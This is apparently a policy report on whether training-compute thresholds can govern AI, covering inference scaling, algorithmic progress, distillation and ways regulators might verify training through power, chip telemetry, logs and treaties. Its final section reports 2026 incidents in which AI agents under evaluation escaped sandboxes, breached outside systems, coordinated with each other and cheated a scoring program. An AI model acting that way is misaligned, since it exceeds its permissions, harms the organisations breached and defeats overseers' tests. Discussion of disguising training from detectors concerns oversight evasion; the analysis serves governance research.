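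Compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, but it mattered much more for the best ones. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the performance of the best early model to compute, and 88% of the performance of GPT-4.5, the best late one. Training compute for the top models in their data grew nearly 5,000-fold, far more than any gain in efficiency. The 5,000-fold figure is uncertain because OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4.5's training compute.

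Models with similar counts are much harder to rank. Among models from the same company and period, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency got as much out of their compute as those at the 10th percentile would have got from 41 times more. In the equation, that is the difference between scoring 65% and 35% with the same FLOP. Grok 4 is a familiar case. Its developer pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

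These results suit a filter, which has to separate the largest runs from thousands of much smaller ones, but they are discouraging for a ban. The least compute with which a major developer reached 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold over the period, and nearly 8,000-fold when Mertens and colleagues included small developers. Anyone setting a ceiling would have to allow for the same kind of decline, although 15% is a low score and MMLU-Pro doesn't test for danger. The equation also ignores how much compute each model used to answer the questions. That omission became serious as reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, spread from late 2024.

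### Inference after training and during it

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes two ways of using extra inference. A developer or customer can use it at deployment, by letting the finished model work longer on each question. The developer can also use it during training, by running a model at length and training a new model on the results.

Inference at deployment weakens thresholds because it raises performance without adding to the training count. Ord gives a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

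effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Under this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). Its actual training compute is well below the EU's threshold, but a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP would be above California's.

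A ten-thousandfold increase in inference compute costs little for someone with only a few questions, and becomes expensive only when a company offers it to millions of customers. A thousand-token answer from the example model with 200 billion active parameters takes 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand times that is 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one H100 at 20% utilisation can perform in less than six hours, for about $10 at Heim and Koessler's rental price. At the same hourly price and 40% utilisation, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP costs about $1.3 billion.

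The rule fails when more inference compute stops helping. Ord acknowledged that many techniques reach a plateau, and that most of a hundred-thousandfold increase in inference compute might be wasted on a GPT-4-level model, but he expected developers to raise the plateaus quickly. OpenAI had already shown that its o3 model could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

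Inference during training poses a different problem. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. It started with a model that judged positions without looking ahead. A search procedure ran the model thousands of times to look many moves ahead, and so played much better than the model alone. DeepMind then trained the model to predict what the search would choose, ran the search with the improved model, and repeated the cycle. After 40 days, the program with search reached 5,185 on the Elo scale of playing strength. The model alone reached 3,055, about the level of a human professional.

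Ord doesn't know whether this cycle, called iterated distillation and amplification, would take language models as far. If it did, a FLOP count could still include the compute it used, since the European Commission counts compute used for synthetic data and reinforcement learning. But a developer could improve its models a great deal internally before the EU's duties applied.

Ord suggests a two-part rule to keep training-compute thresholds useful when models gain capability from inference at deployment. It would cover every model above 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining, and also models above a lower figure, such as 10²⁴, if post-training had taught them to benefit from large amounts of inference. He admits that this would be more complex and less clear-cut. The rule may also now be nearly equivalent to a single threshold of 10²⁴, because leading developers routinely give their models such training.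 Counting the inference itself would be harder still, because each user decides how long to run a model, whereas its training compute is fixed.

Ord wrote in February 2025, when press reports suggested that larger pretraining runs were bringing only modest gains. Pretraining has continued to advance since then. Grok 4 was pretrained on a record amount of data, and perplexity scores OpenAI published in late 2026 show that its models improved sharply that year.

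### The exchange rate

The usual starting point is Villalobos and Atkinson's July 2023 estimate of how much extra inference would make up for a smaller training run. It predates the first reasoning models and covers several techniques, including repeated sampling (generating many answers and keeping the best).

| Kind of task | Increase in inference per task | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
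| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts or skills | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning, or tasks that split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Answers that are cheap to check, such as code and formal proofs | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

They expected the last row to apply to few economically important tasks. They also thought that combining techniques would usually save no more than a factor of 100 to 1,000, because techniques that work in similar ways interfere with each other.

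Since then, reasoning models have made inference far more useful. Epoch AI reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Some of the difference may come from developers putting their best data and largest budgets into reasoning models, rather than from inference.

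*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Solutions kept improving over the whole range, but each tenfold increase in tokens eventually brought a smaller gain than the last. The paper compares this with independent sampling, in which the agent starts afresh many times and keeps its best attempt. Independent sampling gains 400 Elo points for each tenfold increase in attempts, because the larger set is ten times as likely as the smaller one to contain the best attempt, and ten-to-one odds equal 400 Elo points. Agents that kept working on a single attempt gained more than this per tenfold increase in tokens at first, and less later.

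So agents may have no fixed plateau, at least where someone can recognise the best attempt. But the Elo scores compare an agent's solutions with one another, so they don't measure how much training compute the extra tokens could replace.

### A combined score

Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, suggest that regulators could include inference by adding the logarithms of the two kinds of compute:

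score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

They call this measure imperfect and don't estimate the weights a and b. Suppose a is 1, the logarithms are base 10, and inference means the compute used for one answer. Suppose also that system A has ten times the training compute of system B, and B uses a hundred times as much inference as A.

| System | Training FLOP | FLOP per answer | Score if b = 0.7 | Score if b = 0.3 |
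|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10²⁶ | 10¹⁴ | 35.8 | 30.2 |
| B | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁶ | 36.2 | 29.8 |

B is more capable than A with Ord's weight of 0.7 and less capable with a weight of 0.3. The order changes at exactly 0.5, so a regulator using the score would need to know the weight fairly precisely.

No single weight fits every task, partly because some answers are easier to check than others. Suppose a model solves a problem on 20% of its attempts. If a program can recognise a correct answer, the chance of finding one in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. Without such a program, the user might take the most common answer. If only two answers are possible, the most common one will almost always be wrong, and more attempts make that more likely. Extra inference also helps little when the model lacks a fact or skill that the task requires.

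The benefit of a larger budget can differ even within one field. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested security agents on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, and on BOTS v1, in which agents investigate an attack that has already happened. Larger budgets raised success on Cybench, though unevenly, because the agents could try more commands and recover from more mistakes. They helped little on BOTS v1, where agents often spent the extra money on more searches after overlooking the important clue. A weight fitted to the investigations would underestimate what the same model could do as an attacker.

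The sum also puts no limit on how much inference can contribute, which implies that a user could turn any small model into a frontier one by running it long enough. The plateaus contradict this. A more realistic score would stop rising at a certain inference budget, and regulators would have to measure that budget for each model and kind of task.

### What the 2026 data show

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) is the most direct study of what this means for thresholds. Ruiloba Portilla wrote it during a fellowship at MIRI to find out whether developers could use inference to get around the limits in MIRI's draft agreement, which would monitor training runs above 10²² FLOP and ban those above 10²⁴.

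He combined public test results from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. He grouped the results by training compute (from 10²² to 10²⁷ FLOP) and by the number of tokens the models generated, then averaged the ten highest scores for each combination. The four main tests covered difficult science questions, competition mathematics, expert knowledge and reasoning over long documents.

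Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. Scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off, for models from every period examined. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%, while models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million.

Ruiloba Portilla describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference in exchange for one order of magnitude less training. The token counts he quotes differ by a factor of about 14, which is closer to 1.2 orders. Either figure is consistent with the 2023 estimate for ordinary tasks. As he acknowledges, tokens are an imperfect measure of compute, because a smaller model uses fewer FLOP per token. If the models with less training had a third as many active parameters, 14 times as many tokens would take about five times the compute.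 Substituting inference for training could therefore take less compute than he estimates.

He also compared two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Epoch AI estimates their training compute at 5.49 × 10²³ and 4.94 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a ninefold difference. The larger model did better throughout. For each additional token, its score rose about five times as much as the smaller model's on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests agents in customer service. The larger model tended to have the advantage on harder tests, which is mildly reassuring if dangerous tasks are mostly hard. But each line in the comparison has only two points, one for low reasoning effort and one for high.

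Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training compute thresholds are still useful, and recommends that governments allow for the jump in capability that inference can provide when they set them. He also recommends that they keep tracking the exchange rate between training and inference compute and adjust the thresholds if it changes. Newer models can already usually use more tokens before their scores level off. He doesn't calculate corrected figures for the 10²² and 10²⁴ limits, but on his data, a model at the 10²⁴ ceiling could match one with ten times its training compute on some tests. For that reason alone, anyone who thinks danger starts at 10²⁵ would need a ceiling no higher than 10²⁴.

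His data are thin, and they leave out repeated sampling, the technique with the largest savings in the 2023 estimate. He is also less confident about inference during training. The cost of running Artificial Analysis's main set of tests at a given level of performance fell by a median factor of 73 a year, although his estimates ranged from 27 to 32,000 depending on how he combined the data. Cheaper inference makes it easier to generate good training data, but public data can't show whether companies are using it for the cycle that Ord describes.

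### Better algorithms

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given result, even if nobody spends more on inference. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is

years = log(10) ÷ log(g)

If training efficiency triples each year, a result that once took 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10²⁵ FLOP after about 2.1 years, or after about 1.3 years if efficiency grows sixfold each year.

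Estimates of g vary widely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two to six, based on a 2024 study. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about three from the fall in the price of running open models, after removing the part due to cheaper hardware. Mertens and colleagues find that progress shared across the field was 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of their data, which works out to about 3.5 a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites about six for modern models. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds only about 1.6 when data and model size stay fixed. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests that g might be 60, based on the least compute any model has needed to reach each level of an index of test scores.

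| Source | Yearly gain | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP to fall to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | 4.9 years |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 times | 2.1 years |
| Mertens and colleagues | About 3.5 times | 1.8 years |
| *From AGI to ASI* | 6 times | 1.3 years |
| MIRI | 60 times | 7 months |

Much of the disagreement is about what to include. Gundlach's figure leaves out better training data, while MIRI's includes anything that helped a later model match an earlier score. MIRI's wider definition is more relevant to a compute threshold, because a dangerous model below the threshold is a problem whatever made it possible. But MIRI's figure may overstate progress in real ability, since developers can raise test scores by training on similar questions. It also depends on a small number of record-setting models and on outside estimates of their compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025)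 checked progress directly by comparing models from different dates with similar training compute, and found yearly gains that varied by a factor of 16.

A single yearly rate may be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress comes from using more compute, because some methods save far more compute in large runs than in small ones. If so, small runs would improve more slowly than the headline figures suggest, and a low ceiling would stay effective for longer. Mertens and colleagues' 8,000-fold decline seems to suggest the opposite. Both findings could be true if small models have gained less from new architectures than from better data and training on larger models' outputs.

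The uncertainty matters much more for a ban than for a filter. Suppose officials believe that a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today at an ordinary inference budget, and they want a ceiling that will last two years. They divide by ten to allow for heavier inference, which leaves 10²⁵. A threefold yearly gain would lower the ceiling to 1.1 × 10²⁴, and a sixfold gain would lower it to 2.8 × 10²³. A sixtyfold gain would lower it to 2.8 × 10²¹, which is below the MIRI draft's threshold for monitoring runs. Nobody has a well-supported estimate to use in place of the 10²⁶ assumed here.

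Governments would also have to keep lowering the ceiling on training compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model. With a reporting rule, governments can simply lower the threshold, but they would then have to examine more models.

### Distillation and recent models

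Distillation can give a small model some of a large model's ability without a training run of the same size. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that such models may stay below regulatory thresholds. According to The Decoder, Microsoft used less than 10²⁰ FLOP to train Phi-4-reasoning to reason, and Nvidia used about 10²³ for the same stage of Llama-Nemotron Ultra. Both companies relied heavily on data generated by other models. Microsoft's figure is less than a thousandth of the 10²³ FLOP that the MIRI draft would allow for further training of existing models.

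In distillation, a small model learns to copy a more capable "teacher" model, so how fast small models catch up depends partly on progress at the frontier. Under a reporting rule, companies keep producing better teachers. A ban on large training runs would stop that, and small models might then improve more slowly than they do now. But developers could still distill existing teachers, especially those with published parameters.

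Open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by about four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A threshold that covered only the leading models would therefore give regulators perhaps half a year before anyone could download a similarly capable model.

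Those models are hard to compare by compute because few figures are public. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. By contrast, gpt-oss-120b used about half the EU's threshold, and DeepSeek-V3 used less than a third. For most of the leading closed models of 2026, the only figures are rough guesses, such as the 10²⁷ FLOP quoted by a critic of Anthropic's proposed bill.

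### The measurement that is missing

Better data could settle much of this dispute. Researchers would need to plot capability against training compute for models released at about the same time, with each model limited to the same inference budget. Comparing models from the same period removes the effect of algorithmic progress. Fixing the budget prevents a small model that runs for hours from appearing equal to a large one that answers immediately. The budget should be in FLOP rather than tokens, because small models use fewer FLOP per token and can therefore generate more tokens with the same compute.

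Each existing study meets only part of this description. Mertens and colleagues control for date but not inference. Ruiloba Portilla's main comparison controls for tokens but mixes models of different dates. His gpt-oss comparison comes closest, but it covers only two models, both from one company.

Researchers could repeat the test every six months at several budgets, such as 10¹⁵, 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP per task. The tasks would have to include dangerous ones, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, because averages over school and university subjects may hide the abilities that matter. Supporters of a filter would want to see models with much more training compute stay ahead at every budget. If models with less training compute caught up at the largest budget, the filter would be missing models that heavy users could make dangerous. Supporters of a ban would look at the best result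 that any model below the proposed ceiling achieved at the largest budget. How quickly that result rose between rounds would indicate how long the ceiling could last.

Outsiders can't test well whether training compute still predicts capability while companies keep their compute figures secret. The European Commission is better placed, since providers have to send it an estimate for each model above 10²⁵ FLOP. It would still need figures for smaller models, which a ban would permit.

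## Whether regulators can tell training from inference

Officials must be able to tell training from inference to enforce a ceiling on training runs or a pause that permits only inference for outside customers. The AI Futures Project's 70% floor for customers, the MIRI draft's ban on large runs and the American rental rule's exemption for recommender systems require similar distinctions. In each case, a company gains if officials classify its work as permitted.

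Rules on total capacity, such as a moratorium on new data centres or the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, don't require regulators to tell training from inference. Reporting rules require them to do so only roughly, because they need evidence good enough to notice a large discrepancy in what a developer declares but don't have to classify every chip.

### How reinforcement learning mixes the two

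Pretraining constantly alternates between a forward pass, which inference also uses, and a backward pass, which only training needs, so nearly all the work is clearly training.

Reinforcement learning is harder to label as training or inference. The model first writes many attempts at a task, and a chip doing this performs the same calculation as one answering a customer. The software then updates the model's parameters by running forward and backward passes on some or all of the attempts.

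Suppose the example model with 200 billion active parameters writes 16 attempts at a problem, each 10,000 tokens long, and learns from four of them. The calculation has three parts:

writing the attempts = 2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 160,000 = 6.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

forward pass of the update = 2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 40,000 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

backward pass of the update = 4 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 40,000 = 3.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

The total is 1.12 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The share that counts as training depends on the definition.

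| What counts as training | FLOP | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| The backward pass | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | 29% |
| The whole update | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ | 43% |
| The update, plus writing the four attempts it used | 6.4 × 10¹⁶ | 57% |
| Everything that led to the new parameters | 1.12 × 10¹⁷ | 100% |

The European Commission's guidelines use the widest definition of training compute. Under a ceiling on training compute, a developer that counted only backward passes could do three and a half times as much reinforcement learning as one that counted everything.

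The share also changes with the training method. If the model learns from a fraction f of the tokens it writes, the update's share of the calculation is

3f ÷ (1 + 3f).

The update's share of the FLOP is 75% if the model learns from every token and 13% if it learns from one in twenty. If chips run half as efficiently when writing attempts as they do during the update, the 43% of FLOP in the table becomes 27% of chip-hours.

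A legal definition can settle which of these figures to use, but officials would still have to find out how the developer used the text. A conversation with a customer is inference when it takes place, but it becomes training data if the developer later trains a model on it. No instrument attached to the chips could detect during the conversation whether that would happen.

### Sources of evidence

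The table lists the main kinds of evidence, from the least intrusive to the most.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show | Does it work now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and a site's power use | Where a data centre is and roughly how large; possibly the rhythm of a large training run | Which model is running, or why | Images do; researchers have detected training from a site's power only in simulation |
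| Chip sales records | The most a buyer could compute | What the buyer computes; later resale | Yes, with gaps |
| Cloud bills | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | The kind of calculation | Yes, for rented chips |
| Network traffic | Whether many chips are working on one job | What the job is for | Providers log volumes; secure monitoring devices are still at the design stage |
| Chip utilisation | Whether a chip's activity looks like training | What the developer does with generated text | In small tests |
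| Developer logs | Code, data and which outputs the model learned from | Anything the developer leaves out | Yes, if auditors have access |
| Cryptographic proof | That a declared computation took place | That nothing else took place | Not yet |

A determined party may misreport its workloads, so most of the researchers who test these methods also try them on disguised training.

During a large training run, a site's power demand rises and falls about once a second. Inference lacks this rhythm because customers' requests arrive at irregular times. Kimpson and colleagues looked for the rhythm in simulated power traces, using a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that can follow a signal as its frequency drifts. From five minutes of readings taken twice a second, the technique detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

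At that rate, a site that only served customers would set off about three false alarms a day. Combining the readings from a whole day reduced this to three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. But the technique detects a rhythm, and a finished model working through a large batch of documents may produce a similar one. During reinforcement learning, the site would probably look as if it were serving customers while the model was generating its attempts. Nobody has yet tried the technique on measurements from a real data centre.

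Power use is a poor guide to the amount of computation because the energy used per operation varies widely. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this variation on Nvidia A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* In the worst case, power readings alone couldn't rule out undeclared work larger than the machine's entire rated capacity. With the tightest extra checks they considered, including re-running the declared work, the amount that couldn't be ruled out fell to 5.9% of capacity. If that figure held for a site with 100,000 H100s, undeclared work could still reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two days. A government that wants to cap total compute is therefore better off counting chips than measuring power use.

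Sales records and cloud bills together give regulators almost enough information to enforce a limit on computing capacity. They are much less useful for enforcing a limit on training, because a customer who rents a thousand chips for a month gets the same bill whether the chips are used for training or inference.

Network traffic can help regulators tell training from inference, because the chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes network taps that would intercept the data passing between chips and check it against the work a company had declared. Both sides of an agreement would inspect the taps beforehand. Engineers could add some versions to existing chips, but the strongest would need new hardware next to the chip.

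### Recognising training from the chip

Most of the recent experiments measure the chips themselves. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine counters built into Nvidia chips, which report data such as power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They read the counters once a second during 1,404 runs of 162 programs, including image recognition, language models, cryptocurrency mining and scientific simulations. They then built a classifier to recognise training from these readings. It had to track changes over time because a single snapshot wasn't enough. On one common measure, the ratio of calculation to memory traffic, 35% of the 286 non-training set-ups fell within the range typical of training.

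The counters are useful evidence only if the chip's operator can't alter them, which would require security features that chips don't yet have. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores timing signals that might still be informative when inspectors can trust neither the chip nor its host computer.

Inspectors can avoid the problem by using their own instrument. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and recorded the current for five seconds at a time. They found that training was easiest to recognize by its parameter update, during which the chip mostly waits for memory and so briefly draws less power.

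Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe to check whether a chip was doing its declared work. He fitted his detector only to examples of that work (idling, processing prompts or generating answers), and it flagged everything else, so it needed no examples of training.

| Study | Test conditions | Main result | Hardest disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
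| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine Nvidia chip models, up to eight chips at a time | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One chip, 17 language models, 25 non-AI programs | 97% accuracy on models new to the classifier | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra test |
| Kimpson | One chip, one very small model | At least 99.9% of training periods flagged | At least 99.9% flagged |
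| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | At least 96% of runs detected in five minutes | 87% detected within a day |

These rates aren't directly comparable because each study used its own set of disguises. Kimpson's study didn't include the kind that had been most effective at evading the earlier classifiers.

None of the three experiments on real chips reports testing reinforcement learning. They show that a classifier can recognise a parameter update, which would help detect reinforcement learning somewhere in a data centre, but not that it could tell chips generating attempts for that training from chips serving customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that classification works only as long as the activities being classified leave different traces, and these two may leave the same one.

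Kimpson's approach partly avoids this problem. If a company declares that certain chips only serve a particular model to customers, an inspector can check that claim without defining training. But his detector can show only that something undeclared happened, which might be a harmless program or an honest mistake. Kimpson compares its alarms to anomalies in nuclear inspections, which lead to an investigation but don't by themselves show a violation.

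The declaration also has to be complete. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the detector flagged 99.97% of it. When the reference came from a single session, the detector flagged 29% of the same work on other days. Inspectors would therefore have to witness recordings of every permitted workload on several days, and a company that serves many models would need many recordings.

Even an accurate detector could raise too many false alarms at a large site. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. The same rate at a site with 100,000 chips would mean over 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could reduce that number by counting an alarm only when the detector flags many connected chips at once, since a large training run would use thousands of them, but nobody has tested this.

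### Logs and proofs

A developer's logs are the best evidence about reinforcement learning, because they record which attempts the model learned from. To check them, an auditor could ask for copies of the model saved at intervals during training, re-run part of the training and see whether the result matches the saved copies. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls these copies "training transcripts". The auditor has to re-run the training on computers it trusts, and needs the code and data, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets.

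Cryptographic proof could in principle confirm a developer's claim without revealing the details behind it. A chip with secure hardware would sign a record of what it ran, or the developer would supply a mathematical proof that a computation had produced a given result. Ansari rates neither method as ready for inference yet. Kimpson, Baker and Graham say that existing proofs of training depend on the operator's cooperation.

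Even a perfect proof that a company served its customers with a certain model doesn't show what its other chips were doing. An inspector has to add up all the proven work and compare the total with what the company's chips could have done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposed device that would do this calculation, and so might prove that certain operations had not taken place, but the device's design is still at an early stage.

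### International agreements and their secrets

Rival governments can't rely on companies' cooperation, so proposals for treaties combine several methods. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, divide the task in two. Inspectors have to confirm that declared work is what the company says it is, and that no undeclared work is taking place in known data centres or hidden ones. The paper describes six largely independent ways to do this:

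- Security features built into the chips.
- Network taps.
- Sensors such as power meters, combined with re-runs of declared work.
- Programmes for whistleblowers.
- Interviews with staff.
- Ordinary intelligence gathering.

The last three need little new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The first three could become more reliable, but Baker and colleagues think states could probably evade them until researchers have made substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful about the near term because they think physical inspections can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet.

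An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a publication on defence and foreign policy, uses the history of nuclear test bans to argue that inspections have their own drawbacks. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections were needed to settle doubtful cases, but they also gave each side a chance to spy. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept rather than a technical calculation. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspections.

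The article applies this to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. To confirm that a run stayed below the limit, inspectors might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. They could use the same information to learn how quickly a country can mobilise its compute and which sites do national-security work. Better AI tools would help inspectors detect violations but also let them extract more secrets from the data they had stored. The article concludes that improving one part of verification can make another worse.

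Experiments on chips partly support this. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research showing that physical signals from chips can reveal a model's design and even the text that users typed. But their own results suggest that taking fewer readings could limit the exposure. Their probe took ten million readings a second, and the classifier did almost as well when they kept only one reading in 256. Rahman and Tajdari's counters gave 98.2% accuracy with one reading a second. Governments could therefore agree on instruments too slow to pick up much else. The article calls for a stronger guarantee, in which the inspected country could check what inspectors had collected, kept and disclosed, but it expresses doubt that anyone has shown this to be possible against a hostile state.

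Less intrusive evidence may be enough if the agreement is meant to provide warning. The article describes a world in which both countries keep developing AI and only want to avoid being surprised, so missing a training run would matter less than under a ban. But according to the article, a country that expects its lead to bring a lasting monopoly would have no reason to accept even this kind of agreement.

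### Training across many sites

Many of these methods assume that a large training run takes place at one site. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written after the veto of SB 1047 in 2024, argued that this might not remain true. If a developer can train one model at several data centres, a threshold applied to each one separately may miss the run.

In some decentralised training, a large company may link several of its own data centres, for example because no single place can supply enough electricity. Officials will usually know about these sites, so a rule can count them together, as the American rental rule does. Other projects connect volunteers' computers over the internet, and these might not appear on any register.

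The volunteer projects are still small. The table gives estimates of the training compute for four of them, based on the usual formula, 6 × parameters × tokens. The figures for the first three come from *Covenant-72B* (2026), and the figures for the last come from *Agora* (2026).

| Model trained over the internet | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated FLOP | Fraction of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
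| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² | 1/1,700 |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1/350 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1/210 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 1/3,900 |

The company 0G Labs (2026) says it trained a larger model, with 107 billion parameters, in July 2025. Its announcement doesn't make clear how many tokens the model was trained on, so training could have taken more or less compute than Covenant-72B's did.

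Epoch AI estimates that a frontier model had passed 10²⁶ FLOP by February 2025, so Covenant-72B used at most about a two-hundredth of the compute of the largest runs. If the leading models of 2026 took 10²⁷ FLOP, it used about a two-thousandth of their compute. Covenant-72B also used much less compute than the largest fully open project. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes that project, a run on donated compute with 23 billion active parameters and 18 trillion tokens, or about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

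Volunteer networks are therefore not yet a serious gap for thresholds of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, but they matter much more for the low limits in the MIRI draft. All four runs in the table would have exceeded the draft's monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP, and Covenant-72B used almost half the compute allowed under the draft's ceiling.

Pluralis-8B shows how little hardware such a run needs. It took 40 days on 330 contributors' machines, most of them with consumer graphics chips, and processed about 170,000 tokens a second. That speed corresponds to

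6 × (8.6 × 10⁹) × 170,000 ≈ 8.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second,

or about 22 H100s at 40% utilisation. The whole network was therefore only slightly more powerful than the largest cluster the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored, and it was far below the thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues' methods are meant to oversee. It also paid a price for being spread out, with 63% of the efficiency of a conventional H100 cluster.

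A project that invites anyone to contribute is easy for officials to find, because they can join it themselves. Stopping it or testing its model may be harder. In the system behind Pluralis-8B, each machine holds only part of the model and no single party ever has all its parameters, so a regulator can't get them all from one company.

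## Which activity causes which harm

Even if officials could tell training from inference perfectly, they would still have to decide which one to restrict. People on both sides of that decision talk about the activity that causes a harm, but they can mean three different things:

- The activity that made the harm possible, such as the training that taught a model to find flaws in software.
- The activity during which the harm happened, such as a test or a customer's request.
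- The activity where someone could have stopped the harm most cheaply.

When a customer uses a chatbot to write fraudulent emails, the harm happens during inference, although training gave the model its fluency. The least disruptive remedy is to close the customer's account. A ban on training the model would also have prevented the fraud, but it would have prevented every other use of the model too. In accident law, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi similarly argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, even if someone else did the damage.

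### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several cases in which their AI agents used computers or networks without permission. No customer was using the models in the four cases below.

| Incident | Activity under way | How the company found out |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, in July | Evaluation inside OpenAI | Security alert on 19 July, about nine days after the attack began |
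| Breaches of three organisations by Anthropic's models, the earliest in April | Evaluation in an outside partner's test environment | Review of old test records in late July |
| Access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal on 19 June | Training or evaluation inside OpenAI (accounts differ) | Review of old records, by 12 August |
| Contact with an outside chatbot on 20 September | Training run at OpenAI | Monitoring alert |

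The attack on Hugging Face took place while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that the company never meant to release. OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than its products have, to find out what the models could do. Agents that should have worked alone in sealed environments reached the internet and each other, then searched other companies' systems for answers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but they carried on because they wrongly expected the scoring program to check their method.

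OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. Similar behaviour appeared in training runs in May, and one team saw some of it late that month, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't realise how serious it was. In a letter to the company, Rep. Casar's office listed warnings on 26 May, 27 June and 5 July, and complained that OpenAI let the evaluations continue each time. If OpenAI had suspended them on any of those dates, it would have lost some test results and been delayed.

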